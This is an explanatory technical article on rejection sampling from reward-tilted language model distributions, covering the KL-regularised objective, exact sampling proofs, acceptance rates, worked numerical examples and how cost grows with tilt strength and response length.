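# Rejection sampling from reward-tilted language models: exact samples, acceptance rates and truncated versions

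## What is a reward-tilted distribution?

A reward-tilted distribution is a base language model's distribution over responses, reweighted to favor those with higher reward. The base model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The tilt multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Responses with the same reward keep their relative odds.

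This distribution is the theoretical optimum of the most common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model's parameters to raise a reward. Other methods target the same distribution by selecting among many generated responses, without changing the parameters. One of these, rejection sampling, generates whole responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its reward. Without truncation, the kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. Practical versions truncate the procedure by capping the factor, stopping after a fixed number of draws, or both, so their output generally follows the distribution only approximately.

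### The objective and its solution

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of these next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models* (2026) derives this factorisation formally. A language model therefore also defines a distribution over whole responses, and we can ignore the tokens for most of what follows. We write π_ref(y) for the probability that the base model answers a fixed prompt with the response y. A reward r(y) is a single number for each complete response. It may come from a model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks an answer.

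Maximising only the average reward has a bad optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that any probability on a response below the top score lowers the average, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still give the same answer every time.

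The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which for two distributions q and p is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken under the first:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log[ q(y) / p(y) ].

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to a response that p rules out. With logarithms to base e throughout, the objective is

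J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖π_ref),

where E_q is the average under q and the temperature β > 0 sets how much reward must be gained to justify a given departure from the base model. The distribution that maximises J is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The raw weight of a response y is exp(r(y)/β). The normaliser Z is the average raw weight of responses sampled from the base model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities π*(y) sum to one. The weight of y is the ratio w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y), which equals its raw weight divided by Z.

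The proof takes three lines and needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form. Take any distribution q and write out its divergence from π*:

KL(q‖π*) = E_q log[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ] − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z = log Z − J(q)/β.

Rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only if q = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

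The formula is far older than language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. In a companion note, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory and reinforcement learning. He remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule: the base model is the prior, the raw weight acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The letter β can be confusing because *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* use it for the inverse of the temperature, so a large β in their formulas means a strong tilt.

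### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The base model gives A most of the time and C rarely, but C has by far the highest reward.

| Response | Base probability π_ref | Raw weight exp(r/β) | Product | Target π* | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.4375 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 5 |

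The products sum to Z = 1.6, and dividing each product by 1.6 gives the target. C is five times as likely under the target as under the base model. A loses more than a third of its probability but is still the most likely response, because a tilt can only multiply the base model's probabilities.

With β = 1, the raw weights correspond to rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.08. The average reward rises from 0.28 under the base model to 0.74 under π*, whose KL divergence from the base model is 0.27. Subtracting this divergence from the average reward under π* gives 0.47, which is log 1.6, in agreement with the formula for the optimum.

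With the rewards fixed, halving the temperature β squares every raw weight, to 1, 4 and 64, and the target becomes 0.14, 0.20 and 0.65. Doubling β takes square roots, and the target becomes 0.59, 0.30 and 0.12, much closer to the base model. As β grows towards infinity, all raw weights approach 1 and π* approaches π_ref. As β falls towards zero, the top-scoring response outweighs all others and π* approaches plain reward maximisation, except that responses tied for the top share the probability in the proportions the base model gave them. Between these extremes, π* has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same KL from the base model, since one with a higher reward would also have a higher J.

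### Pass/fail rewards

Often the reward is 1 if a proof checks or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that a response from the base model passes. Then Z = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β), and the pass rate under the target is p·exp(1/β)/Z.

Dymetman uses this formula to show that a value of β means little without the base model's pass rate, which varies from prompt to prompt. A target pass rate of 90% requires β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and a little over 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, the target requires no tilt.

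For any β above zero, the target gives failing responses some probability. As β goes to zero, that probability goes to zero, and π* becomes the base model conditioned on passing, which assigns π_ref(y)/p to a response that passes and 0 to one that fails. Among all distributions that give failing responses zero probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, −log p.

We can also obtain the limit directly by multiplying π_ref(y) by the verdict itself instead of an exponential. More generally, we can multiply a base model by any non-negative score and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) formulate language model steering this way, with the correctness of a mathematical answer as the score. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but should otherwise talk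 as before.

Such conditions can be much harder to meet than they sound. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". They counted a 32-token response as a pass if it contained no "e" and did not end early. Six of 10,000 responses passed. At that pass rate, the target distribution, which is the base model conditioned on passing, has a KL of about 7.4 from the base model, compared with 0.27 in the three-response example.

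### Why the target is hard to sample

The raw weight of a response is easy to compute by dividing its reward by β and exponentiating. Its target probability is hard to compute because it depends on Z, which is a sum over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of length 20.

There is good reason to think that no shortcut exists in general for the huge sum that defines the normaliser. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". A language model readily gives the probability of any one such text, but the total over all of them is intractable. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove a precise version of this difficulty. They construct a model that writes m random bits, reads them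 as true/false values for the variables of a logical formula, stops at once if the formula is true, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking one set of values is easy. But the probability that the model stops at the earlier point is exactly the fraction of all 2^m settings that satisfy the formula. Computing this normaliser therefore amounts to counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula, a problem for which computer scientists know no efficient method and expect none. This is a worst-case result, and the normaliser may be much easier to compute for a particular prompt and reward.

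A sampler does not strictly need Z, only outputs with the right frequencies. The natural way to get them from a language model is to write the response token by token, with each next-token probability adjusted for the tilt, and there the same kind of sum comes back at every step. The right adjustment depends on what Rohatgi and colleagues call the value function, the expected final score of a partial response when the base model completes it:

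V(y_1…y_h) = E_{π_ref}[ score of the complete response | y_1…y_h ].

For a pass/fail score this is the chance that a response which begins this way will end up passing. For the exponential tilt it is the average raw weight over all completions. Summing π* over all the completions of a prefix gives π_ref(prefix)·V(prefix)/Z, and dividing the result for one prefix by the result for the prefix one token shorter yields the exact rule:

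π*(y_h | y_1…y_{h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | y_1…y_{h−1}) · V(y_1…y_h) / V(y_1…y_{h−1}).

The value of the empty prefix is Z itself.

Suppose that A and C begin with the same token and B with a different one. The base model writes the shared token with probability 0.75, and its value is (0.70·1 + 0.05·8)/0.75, or about 1.47. B's first token has probability 0.25 and value 2. The rule gives the shared token a probability of 0.75·1.47/1.6 = 0.6875, which is the target probability of A and C together. The correct probability for the first token therefore depends on C, even though C follows the shared token only one time in fifteen under the base model. The average is easy to compute with three responses, but with a real model it runs over all possible continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing it exactly is typically intractable, so practitioners train approximations.

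Sampling from a distribution token by token can be strictly harder than generating whole strings at once. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state the product of two large random primes and then list the factors. A program that produces the whole document at once can draw the primes first, multiply them and then print everything in order. A program that has to continue the text after the product would have to factor it, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies which distributions can be generated efficiently one token at a time, and starts from the same observation that an efficient generator of whole strings need not provide an efficient way to continue a prefix. This difference explains the appeal of a method that needs only complete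 responses and their raw weights, though it doesn't make whole-response sampling efficient for an arbitrary tilt.

### Sampling error and lost value

Exact sampling may take a lot of compute, so we need a way to measure how far an approximate sampler is from the target. The most concrete measure is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum, over all responses, of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-response example, the TV between the base model and the target is 0.2625, attained by the event "the response is A". If the TV between a sampler and the target is 0.01, their pass rates on any test of a single output differ by at most one percentage point.

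The other measure is KL, and here the derivation of π* pays a second dividend. Let π̂ be the distribution of a sampler's output. Subtracting J(π̂) from the optimum β log Z leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂‖π*).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states the same identity for any candidate π̂, with 1/β in place of β. The identity holds however π̂ was produced, so it applies to both trained models and samplers. On this objective, lost value is proportional to sampling error, and β sets the ratio.

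In the example with β = 1, the maximum value is 0.47. Sampling from the base model gives 0.28, and the gap of 0.19 is exactly KL(π_ref‖π*). Always returning C earns the highest possible reward, 2.08, but has a KL of log 20, about 3.00, from the base model. Its value is therefore −0.92, lower than the base model's. This is 1.39 below the maximum, and that gap is log 4, the KL between "always C" and a target that returns C a quarter of the time.

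A small KL guarantees a small TV, because 2·TV² ≤ KL, but not the reverse. If the target is the base model conditioned on passing, a sampler that returns a failing response once in a million runs may be within a millionth of the target in TV, but its KL from the target is infinite. TV is therefore the usable measure for hard pass/fail targets. For exponential tilts of a bounded reward, the target keeps every response that the base model can produce, and KL stays finite.

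Because of the factor β in the identity, a model can score well on J despite large errors when the tilt is strong (β is small). Dymetman demonstrates this on a toy problem with 27 possible sequences of three tokens, in which a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. He maximised J over a family of models that could not represent the target because their last token could depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.01, the optimised model produced the same passing sequence 99.6% of the time. Its TV from the base model conditioned on passing was about 0.67, although another model in the family came within about 0.37. The optimised model still scored well on J because almost all its outputs passed and the penalty for neglecting the other passing sequences was tiny. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for larger models, not as a theorem. A sampler that draws exactly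 from π* produces every passing sequence in its correct proportion at any β.

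## How does rejection sampling produce an exact sample?

Rejection sampling draws from π* without computing Z or any value function, at the cost of throwing responses away. Let r_max be a number that no response's reward exceeds. The algorithm is:

1. Draw a complete response y from the base model and compute its reward r(y).
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u is below exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

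*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) gives the same rule in terms of raw weights, with the acceptance probability equal to the raw weight of y divided by the largest raw weight. If r_max is the highest reward that any response attains, a response with that reward is always accepted. A response with a reward β lower is accepted about 37% of the time, and one with a reward 2β lower about 14% of the time.

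### Why the accepted response follows the target

Write B for exp(r_max/β), the bound on the raw weights. In a single trial, the probability that the base model produces y and the sampler accepts it is

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / B.

Summing this over all responses gives the acceptance rate, a = Z/B. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives the distribution of y given that the sampler accepted it:

[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / B] / [Z/B] = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π*(y).

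Repeating the trial until one succeeds does not change this. The sampler returns y on trial n if the first n − 1 trials end in rejection and trial n then produces y and accepts it. Adding up over n, the total probability of returning y is

Σ_{n≥1} (1 − a)^{n−1} · a · π*(y) = π*(y).

These probabilities sum to one over all responses, so the loop ends with probability one whenever a is above zero.

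In the three-response example the largest raw weight is 8, which makes the acceptance probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1.

| Response | Base probability | Acceptance probability | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1/8 | 0.0875 | 0.4375 |
| B | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The fourth column sums to 0.2, the overall acceptance rate, and the last column is the target. In 10,000 trials the base model produces about 7,000 As, 2,500 Bs and 500 Cs. The sampler keeps about 875 of the As, 625 of the Bs and all of the Cs.

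Because B cancels in the proof, an unnecessarily high bound does not affect the output distribution. With a bound of 16, the acceptance probabilities and the acceptance rate halve, but the last column stays the same. The proof fails for a bound below 8, because C would need an acceptance probability above 1.

The method dates from the first electronic computers. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, John von Neumann (1951) described how a machine could produce random numbers between 0 and 1 with a given density f. His procedure scales f so that it never exceeds 1, draws two uniform numbers X and Y, and keeps X unless Y is greater than the scaled f(X). The pair is a random point in a square, and the procedure keeps the points under the curve, so it keeps more values of X where the curve is high. With a language model, the base model replaces the uniform distribution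 of X, and the raw weight replaces f. Von Neumann observed that the efficiency depends on the ratio of the average of f to its maximum, which is 1.6/8, or 0.2, in the example.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit von Neumann with the first formal solution to the problem of turning draws from one distribution into a draw from another. The term "rejection sampling" is now also used more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for fine-tuning a model on its highest-scoring responses, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use it for returning the best of n draws.

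### What the sampler needs

The sampler needs draws from the base model, the reward of each draw and a valid upper bound on the reward. It doesn't need Z, because the acceptance rule divides by B instead.

Rejection sampling from the base model doesn't need token probabilities either. When proposals come from an arbitrary distribution q, the acceptance probability must be proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). π_ref cancels only if q is the base model, which leaves the raw weight exp(r(y)/β), so an interface that returns only text is enough. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the proposals come from a model already optimised for an imperfect reward. The acceptance rule depends on the probability that model gives each response, so the sampler has to compute a sequence probability for every proposal.

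Rejection sampling doesn't need gradients of the reward, so the reward can be any program that returns a number. For example, *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) samples pairs of a hidden principle and a revised response, and accepts each pair with a probability that increases with the revision's similarity to a reference response. The normaliser cancels, so any measure of similarity between the two texts can serve as the score.

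The bound is the hardest requirement to meet. If the score is a verdict of 0 or 1, or a probability from a classifier, 1 is a valid bound. Other rewards have no obvious upper bound. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, define the reward of a response as the log-odds that an 11-billion-parameter model prefers it to a baseline response, and log-odds can be arbitrarily large. They note that finding the bound can take a lot of computation, and estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 draws instead. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, raise the same difficulty with VGB, an earlier algorithm that uses rejection sampling as a step. A user has to know something about the reward model's quality in advance to set the bound.

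### Pass/fail scores

With a pass/fail score, the algorithm generates responses until one passes. A passing response has acceptance probability 1 and a failing one 0, so step 2 is unnecessary. The accepted response follows the base model's distribution conditioned on passing, even if the pass rate is unknown. The procedure can be slow. In the example of the story without the letter "e", six in 10,000 responses pass, so it takes about 1,700 draws on average to get one.

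Von Neumann's paper contains a small example of the same kind, a way to get a fair coin from a biased one. The method is to toss the coin twice, discard both tosses and start again if they agree, and report the first if they differ. When heads has probability h, heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability h(1 − h), so the reported toss is exactly fair whatever h is. Von Neumann puts the method's efficiency at no more than 25% of ordinary coin tossing. Even with a fair coin, half the pairs agree, and each pair uses two tosses.

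*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) analyses a softer toxicity filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate, which is at most 1, never lowers a probability, so each text keeps at least ε times its base probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token (the average negative log probability of its tokens) therefore rises by at most log(1/ε)/n. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the increase is less than 0.05.

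A sampler that keeps every passing text and keeps each failing text with probability ε draws from the model's distribution exponentially tilted by a 0/1 reward. The temperature of the tilt is β = 1/log(1/ε), which is about 0.22 when ε is 0.01.

### The number of trials

Let T be the number of trials up to and including the first acceptance. Each term of the sum in the proof is a joint probability:

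P(T = n and the output is y) = [(1 − a)^{n−1} · a] · π*(y).

The bracket depends only on n and the last factor only on y, so T and the accepted response are independent. The bracket is the geometric distribution of T, with mean 1/a and standard deviation √(1 − a)/a. In the example, the mean is 5 trials and the standard deviation is about 4.5. About 1% of runs take more than 20 trials.

Runs that return C have the same average length as other runs, even though the base model produces C only once in 20 draws. A run ends on its first trial with probability 0.2, and ends there with C with probability 0.05, so C makes up a quarter of the runs that end on the first trial. It also makes up a quarter of the runs that end on trial 50.

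This independence matters when trials run in parallel. The output is exact if we number the trials in advance and return the accepted response with the lowest number. Returning whichever accepted response finishes first generally biases the output toward short responses, because they take less time to generate. Choosing among accepted responses by their content also biases the output. If the sampler in the example waited for two acceptances and returned the one with the higher reward, it would return C about 44% of the time instead of 25%.

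The trial count T can also be used to estimate 1/Z. Its mean is 1/a = B/Z, so T/B is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) makes this observation for the sampling of single tokens, and warns that inverting the count gives a biased estimate of Z. The bias can be large. In the example, the mean of 1/T is a·log(1/a)/(1 − a), or about 0.40, twice the true acceptance rate. One run in five ends on the first trial and gives an estimate of 1.

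Waiting for a second acceptance removes the bias. If the second acceptance comes on trial N, then N = n has probability (n − 1)·a²·(1 − a)^{n−2}, where a is the acceptance rate. Multiplying by 1/(n − 1) and summing over n ≥ 2 gives a, so 1/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of a. If only Z is needed, it is simpler to average the raw weights of a fixed number of base draws.

### What "exact" covers

"Exact" describes the distribution of the returned response for a given base model, reward and β, not the quality of any particular response. The sampler in the example returns A, the response with the lowest reward, 44% of the time because π* gives A that probability. An exact sampler also doesn't correct a faulty reward. If the reward ranks a wrong answer highest, the sampler returns that answer more often than the base model does.

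The base model here means the distribution the draws actually come from, including the decoding settings. Liu and colleagues generated their candidates with a sampling temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the next-token probabilities, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Even with a perfect bound, their accepted responses would follow a tilt of this altered distribution. Their algorithm also departs from π* because it never accepts the same response twice. If it drew three samples in the three-response example, it would return A, B and C once each, whatever their rewards. The effect is much smaller for long texts, where exact repeats are unlikely.

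Exactness also assumes that the run ends by acceptance, which no fixed number of trials guarantees. If an operator abandons every run after 20 trials, the outputs of successful runs still follow π* exactly, because the number of trials T is independent of the output. The operator only has to decide what to return when a run is unsuccessful. Under a limit on clock time, the outputs of successful runs no longer follow π* exactly, because the limit cuts off long responses more often than short ones.

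In rejection sampling, accepted responses are independent of one another. Metropolis–Hastings, which Zhu and Lu use as a correction step, also works from raw weights but, unlike rejection sampling, needs no bound. It repeatedly proposes a move from one response to another and accepts or refuses it at random. Its distribution generally only approaches the target as the number of steps grows, and neighbouring outputs are correlated.

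### Exact samples as a yardstick

Independent exact samples are useful for measuring how far a faster, approximate sampler is from the target. Let q be the distribution of such a sampler. The derivation of π* gave KL(q‖π*) as log Z − J(q)/β. The divergence in the other direction is

KL(π*‖q) = E_{π*} log[ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / q(y) ] − log Z.

Both contain the unknown log Z, and KL(π*‖q) also requires an average over the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses exact samples to address both problems. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. The twisted version uses learned approximations of the value function to identify which ones are promising.

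A lower bound on log Z is easy to estimate from K responses drawn from the base model. If Ẑ is the average of their raw weights, then the mean of Ẑ is Z, but the mean of log Ẑ is at most log Z because the logarithm is concave.

The upper bound needs one exact sample. Put it in a random position among K − 1 base draws. Compared with K ordinary base draws, this mixed set makes a given list of responses more likely by a factor equal to the average of their weights w, which is Ẑ/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

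E_mixed[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(mixed‖ordinary),

E_ordinary[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(ordinary‖mixed).

Neither divergence can be negative, so log Z lies between the two averages. In the example, log Z is 0.47. With K = 1 the bounds are 0.28 and 0.74, and with K = 2 they are 0.34 and 0.64.

The gap between the bounds also measures the quality of a sampler. Suppose we pick one of the K ordinary draws with probability proportional to its raw weight. The sum of the two KL divergences between the distribution of that pick and π*, one in each direction, is at most the gap. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequential Monte Carlo, with an upper bound on log Z that they believe is new.

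The researchers obtained most of their exact samples by rejection from small models. One task was to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with ten tokens that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model was TinyStories, which writes simple stories, and rejection could take hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one exact sample. They repeated each estimate 20 times, using a different exact sample for the upper bound each time. Averaging over K base draws alone, with K up to 2,048, generally found no passing story, so the lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned value functions eventually closed the gap between the bounds, and it needed far fewer draws when the learned functions also guided the choice of each token.

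For two other tasks, the score was a classifier's probability that a story was toxic or that a product review had one star. The bound is then 1, so the sampler accepts each draw with probability equal to its score. Collecting 2,000 exact samples took several hours for the toxic stories and less than an hour for the reviews.

The exact samples changed the ranking of methods on the toxic stories. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a lower KL(q‖π*) than the method Zhao and colleagues propose, 0.98 against 1.11. But their method had a lower KL(π*‖q), 1.07 against PPO's 1.32. This second measure penalises a sampler for neglecting responses that the target favours, and estimating it requires samples from the target.

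Exact samples do not always require rejection. Zhao and colleagues used a task in which the model had to fill in 15 tokens before a given ending of ten. They generated all 25 tokens from the base model and treated the last ten as the given ending, so the first 15 were an exact sample for that ending. This works only because the endings come from the base model.

Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power to get a stronger tilt. They treated exact samples as unavailable in this setting and computed no upper bound. Rejection sampling would still be exact, because the score never exceeds 1, but the compute required would be an obstacle.

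They also tested exact samples as training data. Most methods did better with exact samples than with the same number of approximate ones. On the toxic stories, KL(π*‖q) for one method fell from 2.48 to 1.50. But the rejection step took so much longer that they do not regard it as a practical way to train.

*How to post-train on a surrogate*, published in October 2026, uses rejection sampling to produce the outputs of its clinical experiment. It also proposes fine-tuning with a bonus reward as another way to reach the same target. In small settings where the target can be computed directly, fine-tuning recovered it to numerical precision, even where rejection sampling would need too many proposals per accepted sample to be practical.

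## How many draws does an exact sample take?

The acceptance rate Z/B is highest when r_max is the highest reward that any response attains. The bound B is then the largest raw weight, and dividing it by Z gives the largest weight, C∞. So

a = Z / exp(r_max/β) = 1/C∞,

and the mean number of draws, 1/a, is C∞. In the three-response example that is 5, the weight of C.

No exact method that selects among the base model's draws needs fewer draws on average. Such a method draws responses one at a time, decides when to stop from the draws so far, and returns one of them. If it makes N draws, a response y appears E[N]·π_ref(y) times on average, so the probability that y appears at all is at most E[N]·π_ref(y). An exact method must return y with probability π*(y), so E[N] ≥ π*(y)/π_ref(y) for every y, and therefore E[N] ≥ C∞. In the example, a quarter of the outputs must be C and the base model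 produces C once in 20 draws on average, so even a method that returns every C it draws needs an average of five draws per output.

### Tilt strength and the range of the reward

Liu and colleagues write the acceptance rate as an average over the base model:

a = E_{π_ref}[ exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) ].

Every term in the acceptance rate rises with β, so a weaker tilt never requires more draws. The rate approaches 1 as β grows towards infinity, and only responses with the top reward still contribute to it as β falls towards zero.

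The acceptance rate is at least exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, because no term in the formula's average is smaller. It is also at least the total base probability of the top-reward responses, because dropping every other term leaves that probability. In the example, these lower bounds are 1/8 and 0.05, and the true rate is 0.2.

Because the exponential is convex, the bound still holds with r_min replaced by the base model's average reward, which is easy to estimate. This raises the guaranteed acceptance rate in the example from 0.125 to 0.165, so an exact sample takes at most 6.1 draws on average.

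The table shows what happens in the example as the tilt gets stronger.

| β | Raw weights of A, B, C | Z | Acceptance rate | Mean draws | Upper limit from the reward range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1.41, 2.83 | 1.19 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 8 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 64 | 4.9 | 0.077 | 13.1 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 1, 16, 4,096 | 209.5 | 0.051 | 19.6 | 4,096 |

The upper limit in the last column squares each time β halves. The actual number of draws levels off at 20, because the base model produces C once in 20 draws on average and the sampler accepts every C. This levelling off helps less with a real language model, because the response with the highest reward may be so unlikely under the base model that the number of draws levels off too high to matter in practice.

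*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of draws at about exp(R_max/β) for rewards between 0 and R_max. This is a worst case. Since no reward is negative, Z is at least 1 and no weight can exceed exp(R_max/β). The largest weight comes close to that bound only if nearly all the base model's responses have rewards near zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the worst case is e^20, or about 485 million draws.

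This growth comes from the exponential tilt. Huang and colleagues also study a target whose weights are linear in the reward, max(r(y) − λ, 0)/β, with λ chosen to make the weights average 1. Its largest weight is at most 1 + R_max/β, which would be 21 for the same numbers. However, the two targets are different distributions, and the same β does not give the same strength of tilt in both.

If the sampler uses a reward bound of r_max + δ instead of r_max, it needs exp(δ/β) times as many draws. With β = 0.1, a bound that is 0.5 too high means 148 times as many draws. The bound can be too high even when the score has an obvious ceiling. A classifier's probability never exceeds 1, but if the best response to a particular prompt scores 0.9, then at β = 0.05 a bound of 1 requires 7.4 times as many draws as a bound of 0.9.

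### Why the largest weight sets the cost

C∞ is one of three common measures of how far the target lies from the base model. The others are the average coverage C, which is the base model's average of w², and the exponential of KL(π*‖π_ref). All three summarise the same quantity, the weight of a response drawn from the target. C∞ is its maximum, C is its ordinary average, since E_{π_ref}[w²] = E_{π*}[w], and exp(KL) is its geometric average. So exp(KL) ≤ C ≤ C∞ always holds. In the example,

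C∞ = 5,

C = 0.4375·0.625 + 0.3125·1.25 + 0.25·5 ≈ 1.91,

exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) ≈ 1.31.

The two averages count a response according to how often the target produces it. The maximum ignores frequency, so a very rare response can determine how many draws an exact sample takes. Suppose we add a response D with a base probability of one in a million and a raw weight of 1,000, and lower A's probability to make room. D makes up 0.06% of the new target. The exponential of the KL is still 1.31 to two decimals and C rises from 1.91 to 2.30, but C∞ rises from 5 to 625.

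The sampler needs these extra draws on every run, including the runs that return A. To return D in the right proportion, it must accept every D and accept everything else 125 times less often than before. Giving up exactness on D alone would remove nearly all the extra draws, which is the reason for capping the weights.

The example also shows why a small KL is a poor guide to how many draws an exact sample takes. Developers often report the KL between a tuned model and its base model, but a distribution with a KL of 0.27 could need either 5 or 625 draws per exact sample. Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general, and point out that exponential tilts can have an exponentially large C∞ while C stays almost constant.

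Pass/fail targets are an exception. If the base model passes with probability p, every passing response has weight 1/p. Every draw from the target passes, so the maximum, average and geometric average weights are all 1/p.

### Growth with the length of the response

A modest tilt on each token can add up to a very strong tilt on a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues use an example in which everything can be computed. The base model writes H random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the raw weight of a string is e raised to the number of ones. Under the target the bits are still independent, but each is a 1 with probability 0.73. The normaliser is a product of H identical factors, Z = ((1 + e)/2)^H, and the largest raw weight is e^H, for the string of all ones. Therefore

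C∞ = (2e/(1 + e))^H ≈ 1.46^H.

The other two measures also grow exponentially, at lower rates.

| Length H | C∞ (mean draws) | C | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 48 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 180 million | 16,000 | 260 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^16 | 250 million | 66,000 |

No single bit has a weight above 1.46. With an exact value function, a sampler could choose the bits one at a time and use about 146 trials for 100 bits. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the largest weight of a whole response can reach 2^H even if no token's weight exceeds 2. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that, in rejection sampling generally, the largest ratio of target to proposal often grows exponentially with the dimension.

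In the example, the number of draws keeps growing with length because the total reward runs from 0 to H, so longer strings have a wider range of rewards. If the reward is instead the fraction of ones and β is fixed at 0.05, a string of 20 bits still takes about 2,000 draws, because the raw weights are the same as before. But as the strings get longer, the number of draws levels off at e^10, or about 22,000. Nearly all long random strings are about half ones, so Z approaches e^10, while the largest raw weight stays at e^20.

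Constraints that apply to every token get harder to satisfy as responses get longer. In the earlier test of stories without the letter "e", six in 10,000 responses of 32 tokens passed. If the next 32 tokens passed at the same rate, only 3.6 in ten million responses of 64 tokens would pass, and the average number of draws per accepted response would rise from 1,700 to 2.8 million. This is only a rough projection, because a response that has avoided the letter for 32 tokens may be more likely to keep avoiding it.

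### Pass rates as acceptance rates

For a pass/fail score, the acceptance rate is the base model's pass rate on a single attempt. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) measured this rate for two constraints in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. In the first task, Gemma-2B, a small open model, generated 30-token texts, which passed if they contained the string "amazing". The acceptance rate was 0.0023, or about one text in 435. In the second, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories continued a story with a negative opening. A continuation passed if a classifier gave its last sentence a positivity score above 0.98, and about one in 200 did.

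Research on repeated sampling provides many more such rates. It usually reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem with pass rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also the probability that a rejection sampler accepts a response within k draws. In an example from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 0.92 when the pass rate is 0.01, but only 0.025 when it is 0.0001.

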